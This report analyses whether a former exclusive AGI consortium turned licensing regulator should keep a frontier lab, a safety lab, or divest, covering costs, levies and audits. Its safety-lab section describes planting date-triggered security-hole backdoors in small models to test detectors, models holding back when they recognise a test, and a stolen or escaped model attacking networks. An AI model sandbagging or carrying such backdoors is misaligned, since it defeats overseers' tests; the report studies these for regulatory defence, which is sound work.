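# Whether a former exclusive AGI developer turned regulator should keep building frontier models

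## How an exclusive developer could become a regulator, and the three options it would face

An exclusive AGI consortium is a proposed international body with the sole legal right to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term that usually means AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Governments would found the consortium by treaty, ban everyone else from training comparable systems and share the benefits. Researchers and campaigners have published several designs since 2023, but no government has yet set one up.

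The member states might one day end the consortium's monopoly by letting companies and national laboratories resume work on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Someone would then have to decide who may build them and on what terms. The consortium is the obvious candidate, since it already has the treaty and the expertise. It would stop being the world's only developer and become the world's licensing and safety regulator, a change this report calls the conversion. The new regulator would still have its own laboratory, which would put it in an awkward position. It could go on training frontier models alongside the companies it licenses, keep a laboratory for safety research only, or leave development altogether.

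People who design exclusive AGI developers have written a lot about how to start the monopoly but very little about what comes after it. Much of the argument over the three options therefore has to be inferred from their designs and from older institutions.

### What an exclusive consortium is

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the simplest design. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. It would operate from one highly secure facility or, in a looser variant, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Signatory states would outlaw all other advanced training and require cloud-computing companies, whose data centres most AI developers rent, to block any training run above a set size. Export controls on AI chips would stop countries outside the treaty from building their own advanced AI.

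A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, and the total number a developer uses to train a model is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A compute threshold is a total above which the law either requires oversight of a training run or forbids it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which only MAGIC may train models.

Other proposals set different thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a central international laboratory may build models, and a few add a third, above which nobody may. All of these thresholds become outdated, because better algorithms get the same capability from less computing and because a count of training compute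 misses the extra computing that some newer models use while working out an answer. Somebody therefore has to keep revising them. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues describe would require this once a year, while another view calls for it every couple of months. Hausenloy and colleagues give this regulatory power to the developer.

Inside the facility, MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and only then enlarge them slowly. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues describe no end state. They come closest to describing a conversion into a regulator when they write that MAGIC could lay the groundwork for long-term regulation of advanced AI.

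### Why the monopoly might end

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, sets out a design with an expiry date. "Intelsat for AGI" would be a US-led project that takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation behind the first global communications satellite network. The draft treaty creates only an interim arrangement. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, and if necessary an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. The draft leaves the content of the definitive arrangements open, so the members could renew the monopoly or end it. Forethought offers the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so the idea of an expiry date deserves more weight than the year 2045. Forethought's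 *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) supports an expiry date because the first project to build AGI could turn into a de facto world government, and its founders would do better not to make that permanent.

A monopoly could also end because it had achieved its purpose. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes a restriction that holds until experts and policymakers are confident that people can develop and deploy very powerful systems safely. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for at least 20 years. Miotti explains in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that the 20-year figure is mainly meant to make planners check whether their measures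 would hold, not to forecast when the safety problem will be solved.

A restriction of this kind does not require a sole developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous work through FLOP limits and chip tracking until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. If the halt applies to everyone, no laboratory has a privileged position when it ends, so the question of what to do with a former exclusive developer does not arise.

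The monopoly could also erode. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build. They propose lowering the threshold over time and adding a monitoring agency. If that stopped working, the members would probably have to choose between keeping a monopoly they couldn't enforce and licensing the developers who had already evaded it. Political pressure could also weaken the monopoly. Forethought lists reduced innovation and the concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of an international project compared with regulated private companies, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would likely make faster progress on safety than one.

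How the consortium's exclusivity ends seems to matter a good deal for the regulator that follows, though none of these proposals addresses it. If it ends by success, the consortium hands on methods it has reason to trust, and licensing is largely a matter of checking that others follow them or do equally well. If it ends by erosion, the consortium faces capable developers it does not fully control while the safety problem is still unsolved, so it would need to know far more about what its licensees were doing than it would after a success.

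### What a licensing regulator does

The regulator would set standards, license developers who meet them, audit those developers, and withdraw the licence of any who fall short. It could set design standards, which prescribe how to build a model, or performance standards, which prescribe a result and leave the method to the developer. An audit is an outside check of a developer's models, records and practices against those standards.

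Campaigners have proposed national versions of this. ControlAI, a nonprofit that Miotti founded, wants each country to have an independent regulator that licenses frontier developers and checks that their models are safe before, during and after development. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show in advance that a system is safe. His model is nuclear power, where an American operator has to demonstrate that a reactor will raise cancer rates among its neighbours by less than 0.1%. He suggests that an AI developer could, for example, have to provide convincing evidence that a system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that defeating its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000.

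Miotti also admits that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense. Scholefield and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluations, the tests of what a model can do or tends to do, were still an immature science. Rewording a test could change its result significantly, and the UK's AI Security Institute had said that its tests could not certify a system as safe. An official who grants a licence on such evidence is using judgement, and how people acquire good judgement about frontier models is an open question.

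### Where the published designs put development and approval

The designs differ widely on whether to allow a dual role, in which one body both builds a technology and decides who else may build it.

| Design | Who builds the most advanced models | Who oversees other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | MAGIC | National authorities, below the prohibited tier |
| Miotti | MAGIC | MAGIC, or regulators that it certifies |
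| Forethought | Companies under contract to the project | The project itself |

In Miotti's version, MAGIC is both developer and regulator. It sets a moratorium threshold, above which only MAGIC may build, and a lower danger threshold, above which companies must show a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk is acceptable. MAGIC also decides what level of risk is acceptable. The conflict of interest is milder than it looks, because the supervised companies work below the moratorium threshold and do not compete with MAGIC. If an exclusive developer became a regulator, other companies could build frontier models too, so a regulator that kept building them would be judging its direct rivals.

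Intelsat for AGI comes much closer to that position from the start. Member countries may train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model does not become able to meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project lose their trading privileges if they train above that threshold without permission. The project therefore builds AGI while deciding who else may train at scale, and it reserves for itself the ability to automate AI research, which would let a rival catch up fastest.

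The United States holds 52% of the votes, and ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Forethought's list of major decisions that need two-thirds includes enforcing the project's agreements but not approving a member's training run. If that list is complete, the United States could grant or refuse a training permit alone but would need allies' votes to punish a breach.

Other proposals separate development from regulation. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) also reserve very high-risk AI for an international joint laboratory and license the tier beneath it. But they list the laboratory separately from the agency that sets standards and monitors compliance, the council that takes political decisions, and the mechanism that settles disputes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise proposes an International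 AI Agency and a separate US-led partnership of governments and companies that would carry out frontier training runs. If a monopoly of this kind ended, the members would still have to decide what to do with the laboratory, but that decision would not belong to the body that licensed its competitors.

*A Narrow Path* is harder to classify. Its executive summary has international institutions oversee AI in a second phase, called Stability, and leaves the science of controllable AI to a third, called Flourishing. The summary does not specify whether a laboratory and a safety commission should be in one body or two, so it does not support either arrangement.

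### What the consortium holds on the day of conversion

By the time its monopoly ended, the consortium would have assets that no newcomer could match. The proposals contain no list of these assets, but their rules on secrecy and ownership indicate roughly what they would be.

- Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. Forethought would encrypt them and divide them among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could unlock them, so the regulator might be unable to use or sell its own best model without their consent.
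- Chips and data centres. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, with half of the computing in the United States and kill switches within reach of every founding member's leadership.
- Staff. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, sign secrecy agreements that carry the threat of prison, and accept a ban on similar work after they leave. Unless the regulator lifted that ban, its licensees could not hire the people who know most.
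- Unpublished methods. Some of these are hazardous even when their purpose is safety. Hausenloy and colleagues give the case of a technique that gets the same capability from a smaller model: apply it to the largest models and they become much stronger.
- Safety records, which would include test results, estimates of risk, and the history of what went wrong and which training runs the staff abandoned.

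Forethought proposes that the project contract out development, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors. Under that arrangement, the project would own the models and the intellectual property, but the contractor would have most of the staff and their working knowledge, and would also be the most likely first applicant for a licence. Forethought's list of major decisions already includes whether to pass intellectual property to private companies, so the members could start transferring the laboratory's work well before any conversion into a regulator.

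### The three options

With a full lab, the regulator keeps training its own frontier models, whether or not it sells them. Even if it used them only to study risks or to test licensees' systems, it would have a dual role, because it would be building the same class of model that it licenses.

A regulator with a safety lab does research and testing but trains no frontier models. Its staff could run and probe licensees' models and train small ones for experiments. They could also keep the weights from the monopoly years, which would be the best in the world at conversion but would fall behind as licensees advanced. A team that took a licensee's model and trained it much further would in effect be building a frontier model, so the boundary with a full lab needs care. A workable rule might be that a safety lab never does anything for which an outsider would need a frontier licence.

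Divestment means that the regulator sells, transfers or closes its development work. It keeps its licensing officers and inspectors and has others do any laboratory work it needs. Sale, transfer and closure have quite different effects. A buyer would immediately become the strongest licensee, with the consortium's methods and perhaps its staff. Closure would remove the laboratory as a competitor, and what its staff had learned could be dispersed or lost.

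The choice between these options depends largely on three factual questions. One is whether a regulator has to build frontier models to judge them. If licensing officers can learn what they need only by training such models, the case for a full lab is strong whatever its other drawbacks. If access to licensees' models and records is enough, a safety lab or even divestment will do.

Builders may also favour their own designs. A regulator could sincerely come to believe that the safe way to build is the way its own engineers build, and write that belief into its standards. From the start, MAGIC would have a mandate to prefer certain architectures. Giving up frontier training would not remove this risk at once, because the same people might staff the safety lab and bring their habits of thought with them.

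The remaining question is whether a regulator that builds models would treat its rivals unfairly, by delaying their licences, auditing them more strictly than itself or learning from the secrets they must disclose. It could do so even under neutral standards, and its incentive would be strongest if it earned money or prestige from its own models. A reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD, apparently the plan's joint developer, should raise money as companies do, by selling stock and subscriptions. A consortium funded this way would have customers to lose when it became a regulator.

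## The case for keeping a full frontier laboratory

People who want the regulator to keep building frontier models can borrow their best argument from nuclear policy. In early 1946, a board of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* for a US State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as it is better known, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material and carry out all research on explosives. Nations and companies could do safer work under its licence, such as running small research reactors.

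### Why the 1946 board wanted a builder

The board first tried to design a system in which nations ran their own nuclear industries and international inspectors made sure that nobody built a bomb. It concluded unanimously that this would not work. Most steps towards a bomb are also steps towards a power station, so an inspector who finds a working reactor learns very little about its owner's intentions. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that one diffusion plant, a factory that separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.

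Inspectors would also fall behind the science. They could not look for a process they had never heard of, and an operator who discovered one would have good reason to hide it. The board thought that a controlling agency had to be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone trying to evade it, and that it could not remain so if it only inspected.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board doubted that an agency that only policed others could hire the right people, because checking accounts and looking for bad faith is dreary work. It compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition enforcement squads. But the board put most weight on national rivalry. Countries competing in the same dangerous work would suspect each other of cheating, and that suspicion would give them a motive to cheat.

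An authority that did the dangerous work would avoid much of this. Able scientists would join it, as able young people had joined the airlines, because the field was growing and they could help build it. The Authority would study atomic explosives mainly to be the first to learn of any new route to a bomb, so that it could extend its controls in time. Inspection would become partly a by-product of its other work. Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority's engineers would visit licensed power reactors to give technical advice, and the board expected them to notice far more than an inspector would.

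The Authority could also choose methods that were easy to check. For example, it might leave a uranium deposit alone because nobody could audit the mining properly.

Finally, when only one operator may lawfully do something, anyone else doing it is a warning sign. If only the Authority may mine uranium, the opening of any other mine is a "red light", whatever its owner says, whereas if nations may mine it for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to find out what each mine is for.

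The United States took a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the General Assembly suspended the negotiations in November 1949. The Authority was never created, so the board's carefully reasoned prediction that it would attract good scientists and spot dangers early has not been tested.

### Which reasons survive once others may build

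The board proposed to license only reactors that were too small to be dangerous or that ran on fuel the Authority had first made unsuitable for weapons. That resembles MAGIC before the conversion, when companies worked below a threshold and only the consortium worked above it. After the conversion, licensees would train frontier models themselves, which would be like licensing companies to run the plants that make bomb material.

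The warning-sign argument fails once several companies have permission for huge training runs, because such a run is then no longer suspicious in itself. An unlicensed run would still be a warning sign, but only because the law requires a licence, and it would be just as clear a sign if the regulator had no laboratory. The regulator would also have to judge whether its licensees were doing lawful work in a lawful way, which is the task the board considered much harder.

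The argument from rivalry is harder for supporters of a full lab to use. The board believed that no inspection system could cope once rivals were doing the dangerous work, so its case as a whole counts against ending the monopoly. Anyone who uses that case to defend a full lab after the conversion has already set aside its main conclusion. They can keep only its points about knowledge and staff, and perhaps its point about methods that are easy to check. A lab that found a more checkable way to train a model could publish it for licensees to copy, though the lab might also become too attached to its own method.

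The knowledge argument still holds in a weaker form. The 1946 Authority would have known the most because nobody else did the work. A regulator with a full lab would be one developer among several, and it would not learn what a licensee had discovered last month by training its own models. But its staff would gain the experience to understand what licensees disclosed and to notice when something was missing. The regulator would also have some knowledge that didn't depend on licensees being honest. The gain would be small, though, if outside evaluators with good access could learn nearly as much.

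The staffing argument may hold up best, because the regulator would be hiring from the same small group of people as its licensees. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and they think such a public project could draw many of them home with good salaries, leading-edge work and a public mission. The count includes people who were born abroad and have spent their careers in California, so it is better evidence of who could be asked than of who would come. A regulator could also have the trouble that Abecassis and colleagues describe at Meta, which seems to have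 struggled to reach the frontier despite plenty of computing and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers.

The consortium would at least already have its staff when it became a regulator, and a full lab would give them a reason to stay. But the 1946 board compared an agency that builds with one that only polices. It did not consider a laboratory that does original safety research without building the dangerous technology, so the board's staffing argument is much stronger against divestment than against a safety lab.

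### What the regulator could do with its own model

The case of AI adds some arguments that the 1946 board had no reason to make. The arguments about comparison and emergencies are inferred from the position a regulator would be in, and none of the consortium designs develops them.

If a licensee says that a proposed safeguard would make its model much less useful, a regulator with a comparable model could apply the safeguard to its own model and measure the loss. It could also test a claim that some dangerous ability always comes with a useful one. Without such a model, the regulator would have to take the licensee's word or rely on consultants who may hope to work for the licensee later.

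However, a regulator can often test claims that a safeguard is too burdensome on the licensee's own model, given a copy and the right to modify it. This would be fairer than testing on the regulator's model, since a safeguard may burden one model much more than another. Comparing licensees with each other would also settle many disputes. If three companies have adopted a safeguard, a fourth will struggle to argue that it is ruinous. A public frontier model seems to add most in the narrower set of cases where the claim is about training a model from the start, which tests on a finished copy can't settle, and all the licensees have the same interest in exaggerating the burden.

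According to the emergency argument, a regulator needs its own frontier model in case a licensee's model is stolen, or escapes its developer's control, and attacks computer networks. Defenders would probably need AI of similar strength to find the networks' weak points first. A regulator without such a model would have to ask a licensee for help, possibly the one whose system had just failed. Abecassis and colleagues similarly argue that national governments should not base defence planning or critical infrastructure on models that a supplier may legally withdraw.

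A regulator is in a better position than those governments because it writes the licences. It could require every licensee to keep a working copy of its best model ready for emergencies, under the regulator's control. The regulator would then have the capability without having to train a model. But it would not have staff used to running such a system under pressure, which may be the real advantage of a full lab. However, the regulator's own model would be one more powerful system that someone could steal or that could fail, perhaps from the same flaw as the licensees' models if everyone had trained them in similar ways.

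A public model might also make it easier to suspend a licence. If hospitals and banks depended on a licensee's model, switching it off could do a lot of harm, and the licensee would know that the regulator was reluctant to do it. The threat would be more believable if the regulator could move those users to its own model, though it would need a great many chips in reserve to do so. If there were several licensees, the others could serve those users instead, so the argument is strongest when only one or two companies are licensed.

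The last argument is that a regulator ahead of its licensees would see dangers first. It might find that models above a certain size had begun to deceive the people testing them, and write a rule before any licensee trained one that large. Forethought also values a lead, because a project that was well ahead could slow down at critical moments, and even a few months' pause might be very valuable. Forethought accepts that the very large training runs needed to get ahead would bring AGI sooner, but considers the ability to stop and start worth it.

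### Racing, and power over rivals

Forethought was describing a project with a monopoly, or something close to one. A regulator with licensees would have to defend its lead. It could spend more and move faster, but then it would be racing the companies it was supposed to restrain, and some of the dangers it saw first would exist only because it had built them. Or it could refuse to license anything as capable as its own best model, which would keep it ahead without a race but effectively preserve its monopoly.

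The pressure to race can leave a company feeling unable to stop alone, even when it sees the danger clearly. One example is in the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the prospectus that American companies publish before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that using AI to speed up this research may make capabilities advance faster than safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

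A public laboratory would have no shareholders to satisfy. Abecassis and colleagues count this in favour of their partnership, which would not have to chase short-term profit or market share. But they also warn that time is short and that nations will probably have to act fast, so public ownership evidently doesn't remove the sense of a race. A better reply is that the regulator, unlike any company, could make everyone stop at once. The objection then depends on whether it would be willing to do so when its own laboratory was about to produce something impressive.

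Concentration of power is a harder objection to answer. The regulator would hold the strongest model and could forbid anyone else to match it. Supporters could fairly reply that the earlier monopoly was worse because it had no licensees at all, but licensees can check the regulator only as far as it lets them grow. It could refuse a training run that would put a company ahead of it, and justify the refusal with test results that no outsider could examine. If frontier models were by then doing much of the research, even a short delay might make the regulator's lead permanent.

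The 1946 board worried about this too. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it wanted the Authority to take on no more exclusive work than security required, and it wanted a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee the Authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. It also wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would gain little, because its rivals would have the same on theirs. The board estimated that the government would then need a year or more to produce enough weapons to matter in a war.

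There is no such delay with AI, since anyone who captured a data centre with the model already running could start using it immediately. Forethought's split weights and kill switches are meant to guard against this, particularly against the United States taking over the data centres once AGI exists. These safeguards protect the member states from each other, but they would do much less for licensees, or for people in countries outside the consortium, if the members agreed to misuse the model. They also would not stop the regulator's own managers from misusing a model they were authorised to run.

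### What a full lab would cost

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. At that growth rate, it would spend about $47 billion in 2026. This is a crude extrapolation, but Anthropic's computing costs suggest a similar scale. They were about $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* in IBTimes UK. Financial Express reported in *Anthropic revised S-1* that the company's computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. That would put about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, a rate of roughly $40 billion a year.

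So $40 billion a year is a reasonable guess at the cost of keeping up with the leaders in late 2026. It may be somewhat high for a laboratory with no customers, because part of Anthropic's bill pays for running models that people use. It is well below OpenAI's total spending. PYMNTS, in *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, so its costs were running at about $84 billion a year.

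A levy on licensees' revenue could pay for the laboratory. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $68 billion. If these two were the only licensees, a $40 billion laboratory would need a levy of 34% on their combined revenue of about $118 billion. At $135 billion, the rate would be about 30%.

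The rate changes a good deal with the assumptions. CNA relays a report that OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027 (*OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). The last column below uses that forecast and assumes that Anthropic does not grow.

| Yearly cost of the laboratory | Levy if licensees earn $118 billion | Levy at $135 billion | Levy at $173 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
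| $10 billion | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| $20 billion | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| $40 billion | 34% | 30% | 23% |
| $80 billion | 68% | 59% | 46% |

Revenue growth helps only if the cost of staying at the frontier grows more slowly. If that cost doubled to $80 billion by 2027, the levy would rise despite OpenAI's extra sales. Google, Meta and other developers would presumably pay as well, which would lower the rates.

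A levy of 34% would cost Anthropic about $23 billion a year and OpenAI about $17 billion. Neither company made an operating profit in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's return to an operating loss, which Financial Express puts at $567 million. The companies would have to raise prices, find more investors or cut their own research. Someone worried about racing might welcome the research cuts, but the companies would certainly complain about paying for a laboratory meant to overtake them.

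The regulator would also need to define revenue carefully. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its total, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. A levy on reported revenue would therefore take more from one company than another for the same sale.

A worse problem with a revenue levy is that the regulator's laboratory would depend on its licensees doing well. In this example, Anthropic would pay 58% of the budget. If the regulator suspended Anthropic's licence, it would lose $23 billion a year in funding for its own researchers unless Anthropic's customers moved to another licensee.

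Member states could pay instead. If the United States contributed in proportion to its 52% share in Forethought's design, it would owe about $21 billion a year. The investors in that design expect a return from the project's monopoly on AGI, and a laboratory that sold nothing would give them none. The remaining option is for the regulator to sell its models, but it would then compete with the companies it licensed, which could bias its licensing decisions. Even then, sales might not cover the laboratory's costs. CNA relays an estimate that OpenAI, one of the largest businesses in the field, will burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027.

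### Cheaper ways to keep building

A laboratory that doesn't sell its models saves the cost of finding and serving customers. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to The Energy Mag in *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). TechSpot reports another $7.5 billion in cost of revenue, largely for running models for users. Dropping both would have saved about 40% of the total. Research would still have cost $19 billion, and with few users, the laboratory would have learned less about how people misuse a model.

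The regulator could save more by training fewer models. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost about $480 million, counting hardware and electricity but not staff. OpenAI's research budget that year was 40 times as large. The difference pays for experiments, failed runs, salaries and other things a developer needs to stay in front. If past growth continues, Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. They warn that the method is unreliable and note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

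A regulator that stayed a few months behind the leaders could copy methods that already worked. It would give up the chance to see dangers first, but it would keep experienced staff and a model for comparison. It would also be less of a threat to everyone else, since it would no longer hold the strongest system. Abecassis and colleagues think that following gets harder over time, because the leaders reinvest their profits and may soon have AI that speeds up their research. But a regulator could order licensees to reveal methods that an ordinary follower would have to work out for itself. Whether it should use those secrets in its own laboratory is a separate question.

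Contracting the work out, as Forethought suggests for its project, would spare the regulator from running a duplicate laboratory. But the contractor would probably be one of its licensees, so the regulator would be a major customer of a firm it might need to punish. A full lab run this way would also own a frontier model but employ few people who knew how to make one, and most of what was left of the 1946 argument would no longer apply.

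Pooled training looks more promising. Developers usually begin with pre-training, the expensive stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members of a pool share the cost of this stage and then adapt the resulting model for their own purposes. The regulator could join such a pool, with member states or even licensees as partners, and get a frontier model for a fraction of the price. But a flaw in the shared model could turn up in everything the partners built from it, and the regulator would be inspecting products it had helped to make.

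Their memo also makes the most direct claim that a public body of this sort could reach the frontier. The economies they have in mind started far behind. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues answer that five planned European sites will each have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027, and that companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. The chips would still come mostly from American companies.

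A former consortium would begin with far more than this, since it would already have the best model in the world and the people who made it. It would need to stay at the frontier rather than catch up, and Abecassis and colleagues are much less confident about that in their memo. They write that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment than the members had planned. They value the European Union's commitments at €20 billion or more. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to Financial Express.

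## The case for keeping only a safety research laboratory

A regulator that kept only a safety lab would avoid most of the cost of building frontier models. More importantly, it would no longer compete with the developers it licenses, so refusing a licence would not put its own model ahead.

The regulator would still have some biases. Researchers tend to like the safeguards they invented, and a laboratory whose budget depends on finding dangers has some incentive to think dangers are common. But any research institute has biases like these, and they seem much milder than wanting a competitor to fail.

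It is less clear whether the regulator would keep enough expertise. Much of what a licensing officer needs to know, such as how to bring out a model's full capabilities and how its safeguards fail, comes from working with models. Staff at a safety lab would do this work daily. At conversion, they would also have the skills needed for very large training runs, such as keeping tens of thousands of chips working together and noticing early that a run is going wrong. The lab would gradually lose those skills as people left and methods changed. After several years, the regulator would probably know about large runs mainly from what licensees told it.

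### The AI Safety Project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of such a laboratory. Its proposed AI Safety Project is modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. Leading researchers would work there on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse, with a great deal of computing power and many engineers. The paper describes safety research as a public good that may be underfunded by default. It assigns the development of frontier models to a separate institution, and setting standards and perhaps monitoring compliance to a third.

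The Project would study frontier models under agreements with their developers. Ho and colleagues, several of whom knew the developers' side from working at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, doubt that developers would grant enough access. A researcher with a copy of a model could steal it, and one who could only send it questions might still clone it by training another model on the answers. Ho and colleagues also worry that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can observe systems during development.

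A regulator would be in a stronger position than the Project because it could make access a condition of the licence. That would solve the laboratory's problem but worsen the licensees' worry, since they couldn't refuse.

At conversion, new licensees would also need some of the consortium's people as in-house safety staff. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, in which a company's safety researcher also holds a post at the Project. This would be a poor idea for a regulator, because someone on a licensee's payroll would help judge that licensee or its competitors. Fixed-term moves, with a waiting period before anyone handled a former employer's case, would be safer but would spread knowledge more slowly.

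### What the laboratory may train

A safety lab could take several forms, depending on what its staff are allowed to train. The narrowest would only study licensees' models, without training any of its own. A broader one would also train small models, including some with deliberate flaws. The broadest would rerun parts of a licensee's training to check its records. The consortium designs do not include these distinctions, so this comparison is an inference from how developers build and test models.

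The access a laboratory needs to study licensees' models depends on the work. According to Ho and colleagues, researchers can develop evaluations and methods of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) through an API, which lets outside programs send a model questions and get answers. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, requires the weights and the design. It may not require the latest models, which companies guard most closely. Access to older models helps a laboratory with general research, but it is less useful to a licensing officer deciding about a particular new model.

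A lab that only studied models could show with one clear success that a model will help with a dangerous task, but it would find it much harder to show that a model won't. If a model fails to write working attack software, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Staff also could not reliably tell from the finished weights what data the model was trained on. If the ban on training were strict, they would have to ask the licensee to retrain a copy to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

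**Training small and flawed models.** Staff can use small models to check whether a safety test works. Suppose they train 20 models to write sound computer code, except when a request contains a certain date, which makes the models add a security hole. Colleagues who don't know about the date then test the models. If they find the flaw in 18, the test is fairly good at finding flaws of this kind. If they find it in only three, a pass is little evidence that a licensee's model has no such flaw. The staff can also change one ingredient of the training at a time, which would cost far too much with a frontier model. They would need chips and ordinary training data, but none of the licensees' secrets.

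Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and a larger model may be better at hiding its flaws, so a cautious regulator would treat a detection rate from small models as optimistic. Planting the flaw in a copy of a licensee's model would be a better test, but it would create a powerful model made untrustworthy on purpose, which the lab would have to guard very carefully.

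An inspector could check whether a licensee trained its model the way it claims by rerunning part of the training. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments in training. The inspector could start from one checkpoint, feed in the recorded data in the recorded order, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If they differ a lot, the record is wrong or incomplete. Small differences are inconclusive, because chips can round numbers differently and a careful cheat could try to hide within that margin.

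An inspector who reruns 10 of a training record's 1,000 equal stretches, chosen at random, uses 1% of the original computing. If the licensee falsified a share *f* of the record, the chance that the sample includes at least one false stretch is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^10. That is 89% if a fifth of the record is false, 40% if a twentieth is, and 1% if only one stretch is. For a 95% chance of catching a record that is one-twentieth false, the inspector would have to rerun nearly 60 stretches, or about 6% of the training. Random reruns are therefore good at exposing an invented record but poor at finding one small batch of harmful data. Inspectors could improve the odds by choosing stretches where the model's abilities suddenly jumped.

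Rerunning a stretch of training requires by far the most access, because the inspector must have the training data, the code, the settings and many checkpoints, which together are a recipe for the model. Even then, a rerun would not reveal a training run that the licensee had left out of its records. Rerunning a stretch near the end of training would also break the suggested rule against doing anything that needs a frontier licence, because that stretch starts and finishes with something close to a frontier model. The regulator could make an exception for reruns on the licensee's own premises, if the inspectors deleted the results afterwards.

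### How far behind a compute cap would keep the laboratory

A lab that may train small models needs a definition of "small". One option is to cap each run at a share of the compute used in the largest licensed run. If the cap is 1% and frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the lab's largest run would use as much compute as the largest frontier run did about 2.9 years earlier (ln 100 / ln 5).

The gap in ability would be smaller if licensees shared their methods, because the lab's run could use everything they had discovered in the past 2.9 years. If better methods each year double what a given amount of computing can achieve, the frontier advances by a factor of 5 × 2 = 10 a year, and the lab is ln 100 / ln 10 = 2 years behind.

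| Cap as a share of the largest frontier run | Lag in computing alone | Lag if shared methods double efficiency each year | Lag if they triple it |
|---|---|---|---|
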